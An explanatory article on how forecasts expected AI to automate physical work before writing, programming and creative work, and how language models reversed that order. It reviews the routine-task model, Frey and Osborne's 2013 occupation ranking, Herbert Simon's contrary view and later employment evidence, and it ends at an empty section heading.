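# The order in which AI capabilities were expected to arrive, and the order in which they came

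## The expected order and the reasons for it

Before 2022, much writing about automation assumed that machines would first take over physical and routine work, such as assembly, driving and form-filling. Skilled thinking, such as programming, would follow, and creative work would come last or never.

AI capabilities arrived in a different order than expected. In the early 2020s, language models began to write fluent prose and working computer code, and related systems began to make pictures from written descriptions. At that time, no robot could tidy an unfamiliar house, and driverless taxis carried passengers in only a few cities.

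The first step of the expected order held, since factory robots and payroll software had done routine work for decades. "Reversal," the usual word for what happened, is therefore slightly too strong. After routine work, however, many people expected machines to take over the truck driver's job well before the illustrator's, and the illustrator's came first.

### Sam Altman's version

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the old expectation several times. According to SwipeFile's *Sam Altman 2021 AI Prediction (it came true)* (2024), Altman predicted in a post of 13 June 2021 that AI would cut the cost of work done on computers faster than the cost of physical work, contrary to what people expected. In April 2022, on the day OpenAI released an image generator, Altman wrote in *DALL•E 2* that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier was that AI would do physical labor first,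 then cognitive labor, and then "maybe someday" creative work. Altman added that it now looked as if the order would be reversed.

The fullest version of the expected order is Sam Altman's from 2023, which Ivanov (2023) copied out in *Sam Altman*, a post on a personal blog. Altman said "everybody thought" that AI would start with physical work, move on to the easier kinds of mental work, and only then reach the hardest kinds, such as programming. They expected creativity to come last, or never, "because maybe it's magical and human".

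Altman's account is a clear and convenient statement of the expected order, but it is weak evidence that the order was widely held. He runs a company that sells the kind of AI that arrived early, and a story in which everyone was surprised does not hurt that company. "Everybody thought" is also not a count of how many people held the view. The 2021 post is slightly better evidence than the later remarks because Altman wrote it before either DALL•E 2 or ChatGPT existed, which makes it a real forecast about AI. It still gives only his impression of what other people expected.

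In 2014 Sam Altman, then president of the startup fund Y Combinator, told a conference that a computer doctor would "out-crunch the numbers", but that no computer system was anywhere near good at cases that called for judgment, creativity or empathy. *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI* (Jones, 2023) compares this with a remark at the same conference in October 2023 that creativity had been "easier for AI than people thought". Altman's 2014 remark is better evidence of what was expected than anything recalled afterwards. It shows that at least one well-informed technologist then held part of the view, that creativity would come late, though the quoted remark does not cover physical work.

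### Capability, deployment and displacement

In Altman's 2022 wording, AI would "impact" physical labor first, and in the 2023 wording it would "do" physical labor first. Those are different forecasts. *Capability* means that a system can do a task, *deployment* means that it is regularly used for the task, and *displacement* means that people lose work because of it. These can happen years apart. A shop may own software that can write its advertisements but not start using it until years later, and may then use it for years without dismissing the copywriter.

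A forecast can therefore have the order right on one of these and wrong on another. Altman, for example, called the order of capabilities early and correctly but misjudged the pace of displacement. In June 2023, as Mollman (2023) reported for Fortune, he said that current systems were very good at doing tasks and not at all good at doing whole jobs. By May 2026, according to City AM's *‘Delighted to be wrong’*, he had admitted that he expected more entry-level office jobs to vanish by then than had.

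Most of the forecasts people quote are unclear about whether they predict capability, adoption or displacement. "Machines will replace drivers" may mean that a vehicle will be able to drive itself, that haulage firms will buy such vehicles, or that drivers will be out of work. The reasons below are mostly about capability, but much of the evidence for them comes from data on jobs and wages, which measure displacement.

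### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that engineers train to predict the next piece of a text. They give it a passage, and it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. They then adjust the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next, and repeat this over an enormous body of text. To write, the trained model picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats. Further training, on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of answers, teaches the model to follow instructions. Because programs are also text, the same training produces a model that can write code.

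In this process, engineers write programs that describe how to learn, and the skill itself ends up in numbers that no one chose by hand. Nobody writes down the rules of grammar, of a sonnet, or of a good cover letter. Before about 2010, nearly everything people believed about the order of automation was based on the assumption that somebody would have to write the rules.

### Routine work and the need for rules

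Three labor economists, Autor, Levy and Murnane, stated that belief in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They asked what computers do, and began with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to holes punched in cards. One surviving program uses more than 10,000 cards to weave a portrait of Jacquard. They argued that a modern computer is vastly faster but, like the loom, carries out stored instructions that fix in advance what it will do in every contingency.

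They therefore defined a task as *routine* if a machine can accomplish it by following explicit programmed rules. Driving to work was non-routine by this definition, even though it is routine in the everyday sense. They also separated manual work from work with information, and combining the two divisions gave four categories of task.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Information work** | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service such as a bank teller's. Computers substitute for workers. | Forming and testing hypotheses, medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing others. Computers make workers more productive. |
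| **Manual work** | Picking and sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers substitute for workers. | Janitorial work, truck driving. Computers make little difference either way. |

Fitting windshields on an assembly line is routine manual work. The car stops in the same place every time, the glass is always the same shape, and an engineer can write out every movement. A bookkeeper adding columns does routine information work, because that procedure is also complete before the work begins.

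For the tasks on the other side of the table, no one can state the procedure. Most adults can read the scrawled handwriting on a personal check in a second, but they cannot say how they do it. Autor and colleagues borrowed this point from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". If a programmer must tell a machine what to do, the machine cannot do tasks that people know how to do but cannot explain. The theory implies that the jobs of janitors and lawyers are safe for the same reason, which is odd for a theory of skill but also one of its strengths.

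The three economists qualified their argument by noting that a machine can take over a job's main function without copying everything a worker does. Cash machines, for example, replaced much of what bank tellers did without verifying signatures or making conversation. They added that engineers can make a non-routine manual task routine by simplifying the surroundings so that the machine never encounters anything unexpected.

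They then put the idea into a small model of the economy:

*Q* = (*L*<sub>R</sub> + *C*)<sup>1−β</sup> *L*<sub>N</sub><sup>β</sup>

Here *Q* is output, *L*<sub>R</sub> is routine labor, *L*<sub>N</sub> is non-routine labor, *C* is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much non-routine work matters to production. Computer capital and routine labor are added together, so a firm can freely swap one for the other. Non-routine labor multiplies the result. The wage for a unit of routine work can therefore be no higher than the price of the computing that would replace it, and every fall in that price lowers the wage by the same proportion. Cheaper computing also makes each non-routine worker more valuable. The ratio of non-routine to routine wages is proportional to the price of computing raised to the power −1/β, so if β is one half, halving the price multiplies the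 ratio by four. Workers who were nearly indifferent between the two kinds of work then leave routine work for non-routine work.

Data on American jobs seemed to support this expectation. The US Department of Labor had sent examiners to rate more than 12,000 occupations for skills such as mathematical reasoning and finger dexterity. Autor and colleagues matched the ratings to census records and scored each year's workforce against the 1960 distribution of tasks, with 50 as the 1960 average. Between 1970 and 1998, analytic non-routine work rose by 6.8 points, and non-routine work with people, such as managing, rose by 11.5. Routine information work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3. Both kinds of routine work had grown during the 1960s, before computers spread widely. Industries that relied more on routine tasks in 1960 also went on to adopt more computers. On average, an industry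 with a routine share ten points higher ranked about 19 points higher in computer use in 1997. This relation was statistically significant but accounted for only a tenth of the variation between industries.

This is good evidence of where computers had replaced people up to 1998, but almost all of those computers ran on rules that someone had written. Four decades of labor statistics could therefore confirm that hand-written rules automate routine work, but could not show what would happen if programmers stopped writing the rules. The paper acknowledges this limit, at least in outline. It says that non-routine information tasks "do not (yet)" lend themselves to computers, and a footnote mentions that engineers were developing neural networks, which had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Readers who took the four cells as a permanent account of human advantage ignored that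 qualification.

The table also does not contain the popular order, in which machines take over physical work first and creative work last. Truck driving and legal writing are in the same column, and the model gives no reason to expect machines to reach one before the other. To get the popular order from the table, someone had to move driving out of the hard column and leave creative work there.

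### How driving moved to the "soon" list

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving in traffic as an example of what computers could not do. Their case was a left turn across oncoming cars, where the driver has to judge speeds and gaps, guess what a pedestrian is about to do, and notice whether the approaching car is slowing. With so many factors involved, they wrote, it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replace the driver. Computers could more or less drive in traffic by October 2010, when Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

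Frey and Osborne (2013) told this story in the opening pages of *The Future of Employment*, which ranked 702 American occupations by how easily computers might take them over. They took it as a sign that the routine-task model had become outdated. Advances in mobile robotics and in machine learning, in which software learns a skill from examples, had carried computers past the limit that Levy and Murnane described. The engineers had combined laser sensors, detailed maps made in advance and software that learned from recorded data, without anyone discovering the rules of the left turn.

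Frey and Osborne expected machines to take over truck driving and legal writing soon, but not persuasion. This moved driving and one kind of professional writing from the "late" list to the "soon" one. The work that stayed on the "late" list required at least one of three abilities they called *engineering bottlenecks*: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. These bottlenecks covered originality and a good deal of delicate work with the hands.

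The expected order reached the public in a cruder form. Videos of cars with nobody steering made driving seem like a solved problem, although dependable driverless service on ordinary streets took far longer than the early demonstrations suggested. In 2013 there was no comparable demonstration of a machine writing a decent short story.

Driving had counted as hard because no one could state its rules. If software could learn to drive without being given those rules, the same argument also failed for every other task on the hard list, including writing and drawing. This did not mean that writing would come soon, but anyone who now expected driving sooner and had not changed their expectations for creative work needed a separate reason. Few people seem to have raised this inconsistency.

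### Language as the last problem

There was a separate reason to expect language to come late. Computer scientists have long used the term *AI-complete* for a problem that seems to require the whole of human intelligence, so that a machine able to solve it could solve everything else as well. Open-ended conversation was a standard example. The term is modeled on "NP-complete", which describes the hardest problems of a certain class. An efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every problem in the class. Calling a problem AI-complete was a judgment about its difficulty, with no proof behind it.

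In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Terry Winograd gave a well-known example of how understanding a sentence can depend on knowledge of the world. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," "they" refers to the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to rely on knowledge of councils, demonstrations and the reasons for refusing a permit. Ordinary talk is full of such ambiguities, and resolving them can require anything a person knows. It therefore seemed that a machine could not hold a real conversation until it knew roughly what people know. Alan Turing had proposed conversation as the test of machine intelligence in 1950 partly because it can cover any subject.

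If language requires general intelligence, machines will not master it before they can drive, sort parcels and do the accounts, because a machine with general intelligence could do all of those too.

Experience with earlier programs supported the same expectation. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements back into questions. Some users found it absorbing, though it understood nothing. For decades, later chatbots used larger sets of canned patterns and also failed when users said something unexpected. Autor and colleagues quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who said in 1999 that the language programs of the day could turn simple sentences into database queries but were "derailed by idioms, metaphors, convoluted syntax, or ungrammatical expressions". Speech recognition could handle words and short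 phrases. Jones recalls that people at the 2014 conference where Altman described creativity as out of reach were discussing IBM's Watson, a question-answering system.

A forecaster who looked at this record in 2010 could reasonably have expected fluent writing to arrive late. But the record had the same weakness as the labor statistics. Nearly all the disappointing programs depended on rules or patterns that people had written by hand, so their failures were closer to one failure repeated many times than to many independent ones.

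A weakness of the argument from AI-completeness is that it treats language as a single task, to be solved entirely or not at all. Plenty of useful writing doesn't require resolving every ambiguity or understanding every fact. A system can write a serviceable cover letter even if it would fail close questioning, just as cash machines were already useful without doing everything a bank teller does. Someone who accepts this can still believe that *complete* mastery of language requires general intelligence, and argue that language models acquired more of that intelligence than anyone expected while learning to predict text. On either reading, the forecast wrongly assumed that nothing valuable would arrive before the whole problem was solved.

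### What machines had replaced before

The last and simplest reason was that earlier machines had replaced physical labor. In 2010, people associated automation with looms, tractors and welding robots, and expected this pattern to continue.

This piece of folk history can be checked against *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025), in which four economists at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management and MIT traced which jobs new technology had affected since the mid-nineteenth century. They used a language model to describe the tasks in each US census occupation for every decade from 1850 to 2010. They then converted these descriptions and the texts of patents into lists of numbers that capture meaning, and measured how similar the two were. A task counted as *exposed* to new technology if its description was similar to the patents of its own time.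 Finally, they compared exposure with later changes in the occupation's employment.

For most of the period, the evidence supports the popular account that machines took over manual work first. *Technological Advance and Labor Demand*, a US National Bureau of Economic Research digest of a study, reports that innovation before 1980 was consistently associated with manual physical tasks. When technology reached manual tasks, employment in those occupations tended to fall, decade after decade. Patents related to interpersonal tasks grew from almost none to only about 5 percent of the total by 2010.

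In the early decades, exposure of cognitive tasks to new technology went with rising employment, because the technology made clerks and engineers more useful and firms hired more of them. After the 1960s, it began to go with job losses. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) dates the start of the shift to around the middle of the century, when cognitive tasks began to grow steadily more exposed, though manual tasks remained the most exposed overall. The paper's own summary puts the turn in the direction of innovation later, around 1980. The two dates can both be right, since the cognitive share of exposure can rise for decades before the overall direction changes. Bryan Seegmiller, one of the economists, calls the result "a 50-year trend in the making".

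The rule that machines replace manual work was already becoming outdated when people applied it to AI. Bookkeepers and telephone operators had been losing work to computers since the 1970s. Autor and colleagues had described this as a reversal, because nineteenth-century office technology had created many clerical jobs. Frey and Osborne note that even nineteenth-century factories mainly displaced skilled artisans, by breaking their crafts into simple steps that unskilled workers could do. In one comparison from the period, two men in an artisan's shop spent 118 hours making a plow, while a steam-powered factory with 52 workers needed under four hours of labor per plow.

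The Kellogg study calls for some caution. It appeared after the order had reversed, and it depends on a language model, so no forecaster in 2013 could have used it. It relies on rough proxies, using patents to represent technology and similarity between texts to represent a machine's ability to replace a worker. The study also simulates the next several years and finds AI shifting demand away from educated, well-paid office workers and toward manual ones. This result does not independently confirm the reversal, because the simulation is built on the assumption that AI will mainly automate cognitive tasks that need little experience. It estimates who gains and loses if that assumption holds.

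The model helps explain why a new capability does not always displace workers. If a technology does nearly everything in a job, as automatic switching did for telephone operators, demand for the workers collapses. If it does only a small part, workers spend more time on the rest, become more productive, and may be in greater demand. Demand can therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same average exposure, so the order in which capabilities arrive does not directly predict the order of job losses.

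### Herbert Simon's different order

Not everyone expected machines to take over physical work first. In the early years of the computer, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the theory of automatic control, warned that the machine "plays no favorites between manual labor and white-collar labor" (*Lessons from the First Automation Crisis*, The American Interest, 2020). The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon went further, and in 1960 proposed nearly the opposite of the later conventional order.

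For a volume on management, Simon answered the editors' question of whether machines would run the corporation of 1985. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his reply at length. Simon thought that copying the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information was "not far off", and he would be surprised if it took more than ten years. But he also wrote, "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs." Machines had already taken over simple, repetitive sequences of looking and grasping, but flexible movement through surroundings that nobody had arranged in advance was hard.

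Simon's reasoning depended on that last condition. Engineers can make a machine cope with a messy world either by building in the flexibility to deal with whatever turns up or by simplifying the world until flexibility is unnecessary. Langlois gives the example of crossing rough country. Explorers on foot relied on the flexibility of the human leg, whereas the railroad companies laid track so that the locomotive needed no flexibility. Factories are largely simplified in this way, but houses and building sites are not, so a machine working there would need something like an animal's eyes and limbs.

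Simon was right about the order on this point but badly wrong about the dates. In the same essay, Simon expected machines to be technically able to perform every human function in an organization in much less than 25 years. The argument for the order did not depend on the dates, however, and early robotics soon supported it. According to an essay in the archive of Ars Electronica, an Austrian festival of art and technology, by the early 1970s programs for pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, while even the leading programs for controlling a robot arm needed hours to locate and lift a handful of blocks. The roboticist Hans Moravec later developed this contrast into a general argument about what is hard for machines.

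Simon also distinguished what machines would be able to do from how people would use them, more clearly than most later forecasters did. To predict that machines will be able to think and decide, Simon wrote, "says nothing of how we shall use them". The division of work would depend on comparative advantage, meaning where the machine's lead over people is largest. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. By the same logic, executives might leave investment decisions to the computer and spend their time handling employees' grievances.

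This dissent was in print for half a century but did little to change the usual view, even among its admirers. Langlois called the 1960 essay marvelous and thought its predictions had held up remarkably well. Yet in 2002 Langlois concluded that machines would go on being "idiots-savants", each good at one well-defined thing, because narrow machines are cheaper to build and run. People would crowd into work that needs judgment or flexible movement, and one of Langlois's examples was driving a truck.

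## Frey and Osborne's ranking of 702 occupations

Eleven years after Langlois put truck driving among the jobs that people would keep, Frey and Osborne gave heavy truck drivers a 79 percent probability of automation. Carl Benedikt Frey is an economist and Michael Osborne a machine-learning researcher, both at Oxford. Their paper is best known for its estimate that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk. The full ranking in the appendix is more useful for comparing the expected order of AI capabilities with the actual one, because few other forecasts from before 2022 are detailed enough to check job by job.

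### The method

Frey and Osborne started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks of each occupation and rates the abilities it requires. They merged some closely related occupations, dropped those with missing data, and had 702 left, covering 138 million jobs.

Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They read each occupation's list of tasks and gave it a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of them, assuming enough data was available, and a 0 if not. Taxi drivers, bus drivers, delivery drivers and forklift operators got a 1, as did paralegals, accountants and technical writers. Surgeons, lawyers, clergy, fashion designers and waiters got a 0, and there were no software jobs among the 70.

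Next they chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent the three engineering bottlenecks. For perception and manipulation, they used finger dexterity, manual dexterity and how often the job requires working in cramped spaces. For creative intelligence, they used originality and knowledge of the fine arts, and for social intelligence, they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. O\*NET illustrates points on these scales with examples. On manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is in the middle, and open-heart surgery is high.

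To extend the labels to the other 632 occupations, they used a *Gaussian process classifier*, a statistical method that guesses the label of a new case from the labels of similar ones. Each occupation is a point *x* with nine coordinates, one for each rating. The method supposes that every point has a hidden score *f*(*x*), a sort of "automatability", and turns the score into a probability:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*f*(*x*)</sup>)

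A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −3 gives 0.05.

Nobody knows the shape of *f*, so the method begins with a probability distribution over the shapes it might have. In a Gaussian process, the scores of any set of occupations follow a joint normal distribution, and a *covariance function* sets how closely the scores of two occupations move together. The one that worked best for Frey and Osborne has this standard form:

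*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² e<sup>−|*x* − *x*′|² / 2ℓ²</sup>

Here |*x* − *x*′| is the distance between the two sets of ratings, ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and *s* sets the typical size of the scores. Two occupations with nearly the same ratings must have nearly the same score, but if their ratings are very different, knowing one score is almost no help in predicting the other. The 70 labels make most of the possible relationships between ratings and scores implausible. An occupation that resembles taxi driving gets a high score, and one that resembles practicing law gets a low score. An occupation unlike any of the 70 labeled ones has a score near zero, which means a probability of about one half.

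Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on a random half of the 70 labels and having it predict the other half, and they repeated this 100 times. Given a random occupation labeled 1 and another labeled 0, the classifier scored the first higher about 89 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a simpler linear model and 50 percent for guessing. This is good evidence that the researchers judged consistently, but no evidence that they judged correctly, because the test checks their judgments only against each other. If they had been consistently wrong about creative work, the classifier would have scored just as well.

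They also treated their own labels as fallible, so the classifier's final probability could contradict a label. They had labeled waiters as not automatable, but waiters have ratings much like those of jobs labeled automatable, and their final probability of being automatable was 0.94. Surveyors had been labeled automatable but ended up with a probability of 0.38.

### Two waves and a plateau

These are some of the results for driving, writing, design and programming, with telemarketers, who came last of the 702, for comparison.

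| Occupation | Probability of automation |
|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 0.99 |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 |
| Technical writers | 0.89 |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 |
| Graphic designers | 0.082 |
| Application software developers | 0.042 |
| Writers and authors | 0.038 |

Frey and Osborne's probabilities don't specify when jobs would be automated, and the two declined to predict how many years any bottleneck would last. But they wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-risk jobs being automated relatively soon, perhaps within a decade or two.

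On that reading, they expected two waves of automation with a "technological plateau" between them. In the first wave, machines would take over most jobs in transport, logistics, factory production and office support, and many in sales, services and construction. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and dexterity, and repair and maintenance jobs would go gradually. The second wave depended on machines acquiring creative and social intelligence, and would reach managers, teachers, scientists and artists. This is close to the popular order, except that routine office work is automated as early as physical work.

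The averages that Frey and Osborne published only weakly support their account of the plateau. They argued that jobs in the middle of the ranking depended mainly on perception and manipulation, because those ratings were relatively high there. But the ratings were about as high in the jobs at greatest risk. Manual dexterity averaged 34 in the middle group and 36 in the high-risk group, and finger dexterity averaged 39 and 40. Only cramped working conditions were clearly more common in the middle group, at 37 against 31. Originality and dealing with people protected workers in this ranking, but manual skill gave almost no protection. In the low-risk group, manual dexterity averaged just 22, while originality averaged 51, against 32 in the high-risk group.

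The method returns a probability of one half when it has little information about a job. A score near the middle of the list, such as the 0.48 for computer programmers, may therefore mean that the classifier could not place the job, rather than that machines will reach it halfway through the sequence.

### Programming and creative work in the 2013 paper

Nine years before ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne gave a fair description of how language models would learn to program. In their survey of recent technology, they wrote that much of software engineers' work might soon be automatable, and that "big databases of code" could eventually let algorithms learn to write programs from a person's specifications. They expected such algorithms to surpass human programmers in time, much as automatically optimized compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, had surpassed hand-written ones.

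Yet application developers got a probability of 0.042, database administrators 0.03 and systems-software developers 0.13. The point about code could not affect these numbers, because none of the nine variables measures how much data exists for a task. Frey and Osborne argued that, outside the bottlenecks, machines could already do almost any task if engineers gathered enough data for it. But the question they used for hand-labeling assumed that the data was available for every job, which removed an important difference between programming and, say, cutting hair. The 70 hand-labeled occupations included no software jobs, so developers probably got their low scores by resembling the civil and electrical engineers whom the group had labeled 0.

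Frey and Osborne saw a similar problem in creative work. They wrote that producing something new was not especially difficult for a computer, and that the main obstacle was stating our creative values clearly enough to encode them in a program. This was the old requirement that somebody must write the rules, which they had dropped for driving. They gave no good reason why a machine could not also learn taste from examples. They added that creative values vary between cultures and over time, so people would disagree about whether a machine was really creative. But people also disagree about human artists and still pay some of them, so disagreement alone need not keep machines out of creative jobs.

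Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015), in *Creativity vs. Robots*, turned this into an explicit forecast about creative jobs for Nesta, a British innovation charity. They used the same kind of classifier to estimate which occupations are creative, this time starting from 120 labeled jobs, and classed 21 percent of American employment as highly creative. Of those workers, 86 percent were at low or no risk of automation, compared with 87 percent in the United Kingdom, and no highly creative American workers were at high risk. They counted software development as creative work and compared the thinking it requires to a choreographer's. Among Britain's creative industries, computer programming had the largest share of low-risk jobs, at 85 percent.

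Bakhshi and colleagues took this as evidence that creativity holds automation back. The evidence is weak because the argument is nearly circular. O\*NET's ratings for originality and fine arts helped the new classifier identify creative jobs and had helped the old one identify jobs safe from automation, so the two sets of results would have agreed whatever machines could do.

### The record on capability

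The ranking did badly at both ends. By the early 2020s, AI systems could draft articles, write working code and produce illustrations, though the ranking had placed writers, developers and artists among the occupations least at risk of automation. It had rated truck drivers as high risk, but driverless trucks were not in regular use.

Frey and Osborne wrote that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and some way of measuring its own subtlety. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) describe a 2024 experiment in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. People rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model by then, at least as funny as human jokes.

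The probability for authors was low, at 0.038, because machines were expected to be unable to do the creative part of the job, and that reason has failed. The number may still turn out to be right, since the probabilities apply to whole occupations and a program that drafts articles does not do everything an author does. But the same standard does not support the high probability for truck drivers, because machines have not taken over the whole of their job.

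Gao and Huang (2026), at aSSIST University in Seoul, compared the 2013 ranking with newer ones more systematically in *The atomic structure of work*. Economists usually give each occupation an *exposure score*, a number for how much of its work a given technology could do or assist. Gao and Huang argue that one number per job leaves out too much. A plumber called to a burst pipe takes down the address, calms the customer, finds the leak, cuts out the damaged section, fits a new one and collects payment. A language model can help with only some of these steps.

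Gao and Huang therefore had four language models break 1,961 O\*NET work activities into 15,817 such steps. Each model wrote a draft, read the others' drafts and voted, and stronger models settled the contested cases. Gao and Huang then grouped the steps by the similarity of their descriptions, without using any exposure score, and afterwards checked how each group rated on different exposure scores. Physical work with tools and planning-and-design work rated at opposite extremes. When they split a third group that mixed very different activities, two of its parts, equipment monitoring and data analysis, also rated at the extremes.

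| Kind of work | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | GPT-4's ratings of tasks, 2023 | Gao and Huang's index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work with tools | 0.703 | 0.086 | 0.058 |
| Equipment monitoring | 0.654 | 0.214 | 0.035 |
| Data analysis | 0.340 | 0.543 | 0.601 |
| Planning and design | 0.287 | 0.497 | 0.504 |

The three scales measure different things, so scores are best compared within each column. In the 2013 column, the two physical kinds of work are far more exposed than the two office kinds, and in both later columns they are far less exposed. The 2026 index reflects more than capability, because activities score lower on it when mistakes would be costly for a business. GPT-4's task ratings give the same result by a different procedure.

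Gao and Huang also sorted the steps into four types: linguistic, perceptual, embodied, and "human-bound" (dependent on a particular person's involvement or accountability). Across 618 occupations, the rank correlation between the 2013 probability and the share of linguistic steps was −0.40. (A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that they are unrelated.) Jobs that mostly involved handling language tended to get low probabilities in 2013, but with many exceptions, since a correlation of that size accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in rank.

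Across occupations, the correlation between the 2013 probabilities and Gao and Huang's 2026 index is −0.08, so the old ranking barely predicts the new one. Gao and Huang stress that the ranking as a whole did not reverse, although the occupations at the extremes changed places. Clerical jobs help explain why the reversal was only partial. Telemarketers had the highest probability in 2013, and they are also among the workers whose tasks best suit a chatbot.

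Some of the swap comes from differences in what the scores count as automation. Frey and Osborne included mobile robots, whereas the newer scores are about generative AI, and some of them treat physical tasks as unexposed by definition. Gao and Huang answer that the choice of what to count reflects each period's beliefs about where the technology is heading. They also point to a score from 2018–2021, based on people's ratings of ten AI applications and made without a language model, that already placed planning and design well above physical work. This only partly answers the objection, because all ten applications were cognitive, so that score also had little to do with robots. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise of planning and data analysis than for the placement of physical work at the bottom, which would need evidence about robots.

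Gao and Huang summarize their explanation in a formula:

*S*<sub>j</sub>(*t*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> ω<sub>kj</sub> Ψ<sub>k</sub>(*t*) Γ<sub>k</sub>(*t*)

*S* is the exposure of occupation *j* at time *t*, and the sum runs over the four types of step. For each type *k*, ω is its share of the occupation's steps, Ψ is how good machines are at it, and Γ is how much risk institutions will accept in letting machines do it. Linguistic steps make up 95 percent of planning and design, so its exposure rises almost as fast as machines' ability to handle language. Physical work with tools is 56 percent embodied and 15 percent linguistic, so its exposure hardly changes as that ability improves.

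They present the formula as bookkeeping, not as a model fitted to data. It shows why an exposure ranking can go out of date even when the work stays the same. But a forecaster has to supply the values of Ψ. Anyone who had chosen those values in 2013, based on that year's hopes for robots and doubts about AI's ability to use language, would have got a ranking similar to Frey and Osborne's.

The mistake had practical consequences, because people use such rankings to choose careers and training. In the 2013 ranking, exposure fell steeply as wages and education rose, and Frey and Osborne advised workers to acquire creative and social skills. Gao and Huang find that the occupational groups whose work is most linguistic now tend to be better educated and better paid. Median earnings range from about $34,000 in the most physical groups to $80,000 in the most linguistic. Someone who retrained for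 creative office work because of the 2013 ranking moved into work more exposed to AI.

### The record on employment

The 2013 ranking looks better on employment. Broady and colleagues matched its probabilities to American employment figures for 70 occupations. Between 2019 and 2024, employment fell by an average of 3 percent in the high-risk occupations and 6 percent in the moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk ones.

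They also divided the same occupations by how well their tasks suit current AI, using scores that other researchers had derived from 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Total employment grew by 4 percent in the most suitable occupations, which include writing, sales and customer service, and fell by about 1 percent in the least suitable, which are mostly manual. Over these five years, the 2013 forecast therefore predicted job losses better than a measure of what people used AI for.

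Neither comparison is strong evidence. Broady and colleagues make no claim about causes, and the period includes the pandemic. The averages for the three risk groups also count every occupation equally, however small. Employment of models, whom Frey and Osborne had put at 0.98, grew by 131 percent, while employment of telemarketers fell by 51 percent, and both are in the high-risk group. Medians are less sensitive to such cases. The median high-risk occupation lost 3 or 4 percent of its jobs, and the median low-risk occupation barely changed. This still fits the ranking, but the gap is smaller than the gap between the averages.

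Within the high-risk group, the jobs that best suit a chatbot also did worse than the manual ones, with a median change in employment of −7 percent against −2 percent. Employment fell by 47 percent for switchboard operators and 33 percent for proofreaders, while it rose by 28 percent for forklift and tractor operators. Some manual jobs, such as roofers' helpers, also had heavy losses, so the pattern is only a tendency. It fits the view that the ranking's success in predicting employment came mainly from routine office work, which nearly every forecast expected to be automated early.

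The result also depends on the years chosen. Most of the five-year period came before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. From 2022 to 2024, employment grew by nearly 6 percent in the occupations least suited to AI and by about 2 percent in those most suited to it, the opposite of the five-year result. Recovery from the pandemic may explain part of this, since the manual jobs had further to recover.

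Frey and Osborne wrote in their 2013 paper that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs machines would actually replace, but many readers took the paper to predict the loss of 47 percent of jobs. Gao and Huang cite a 2021 finding by Georgieff and Milanez that employment in the high-risk occupations had grown over the decade after the forecast, though more slowly than in the low-risk ones.

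More recent data show a gap between young and experienced workers, which a ranking of occupations could not have revealed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in AI-exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19 percent is measured relative to less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of the exposed jobs disappeared.

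The gap has been widening. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put it at 16 percent in an earlier version of the same paper. They found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it, and that they affected the number of jobs more than pay.

According to Fortune (2026), the pattern remained when Brynjolfsson removed the whole technology sector, where companies might have cut hiring for reasons other than AI, and when he separately allowed for the effects of remote work. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and the United Kingdom. These checks rule out the simplest alternative explanations, but comparing jobs exposed to AI with unexposed jobs cannot prove on its own that AI caused the gap.

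If AI did displace workers, it started with junior ones in jobs that Frey and Osborne had often rated as safe in 2013. Their list doesn't separate workers by experience, so a new software developer and one with twenty years' experience have the same estimated probability of automation, 0.042.

### The 2023 reappraisal

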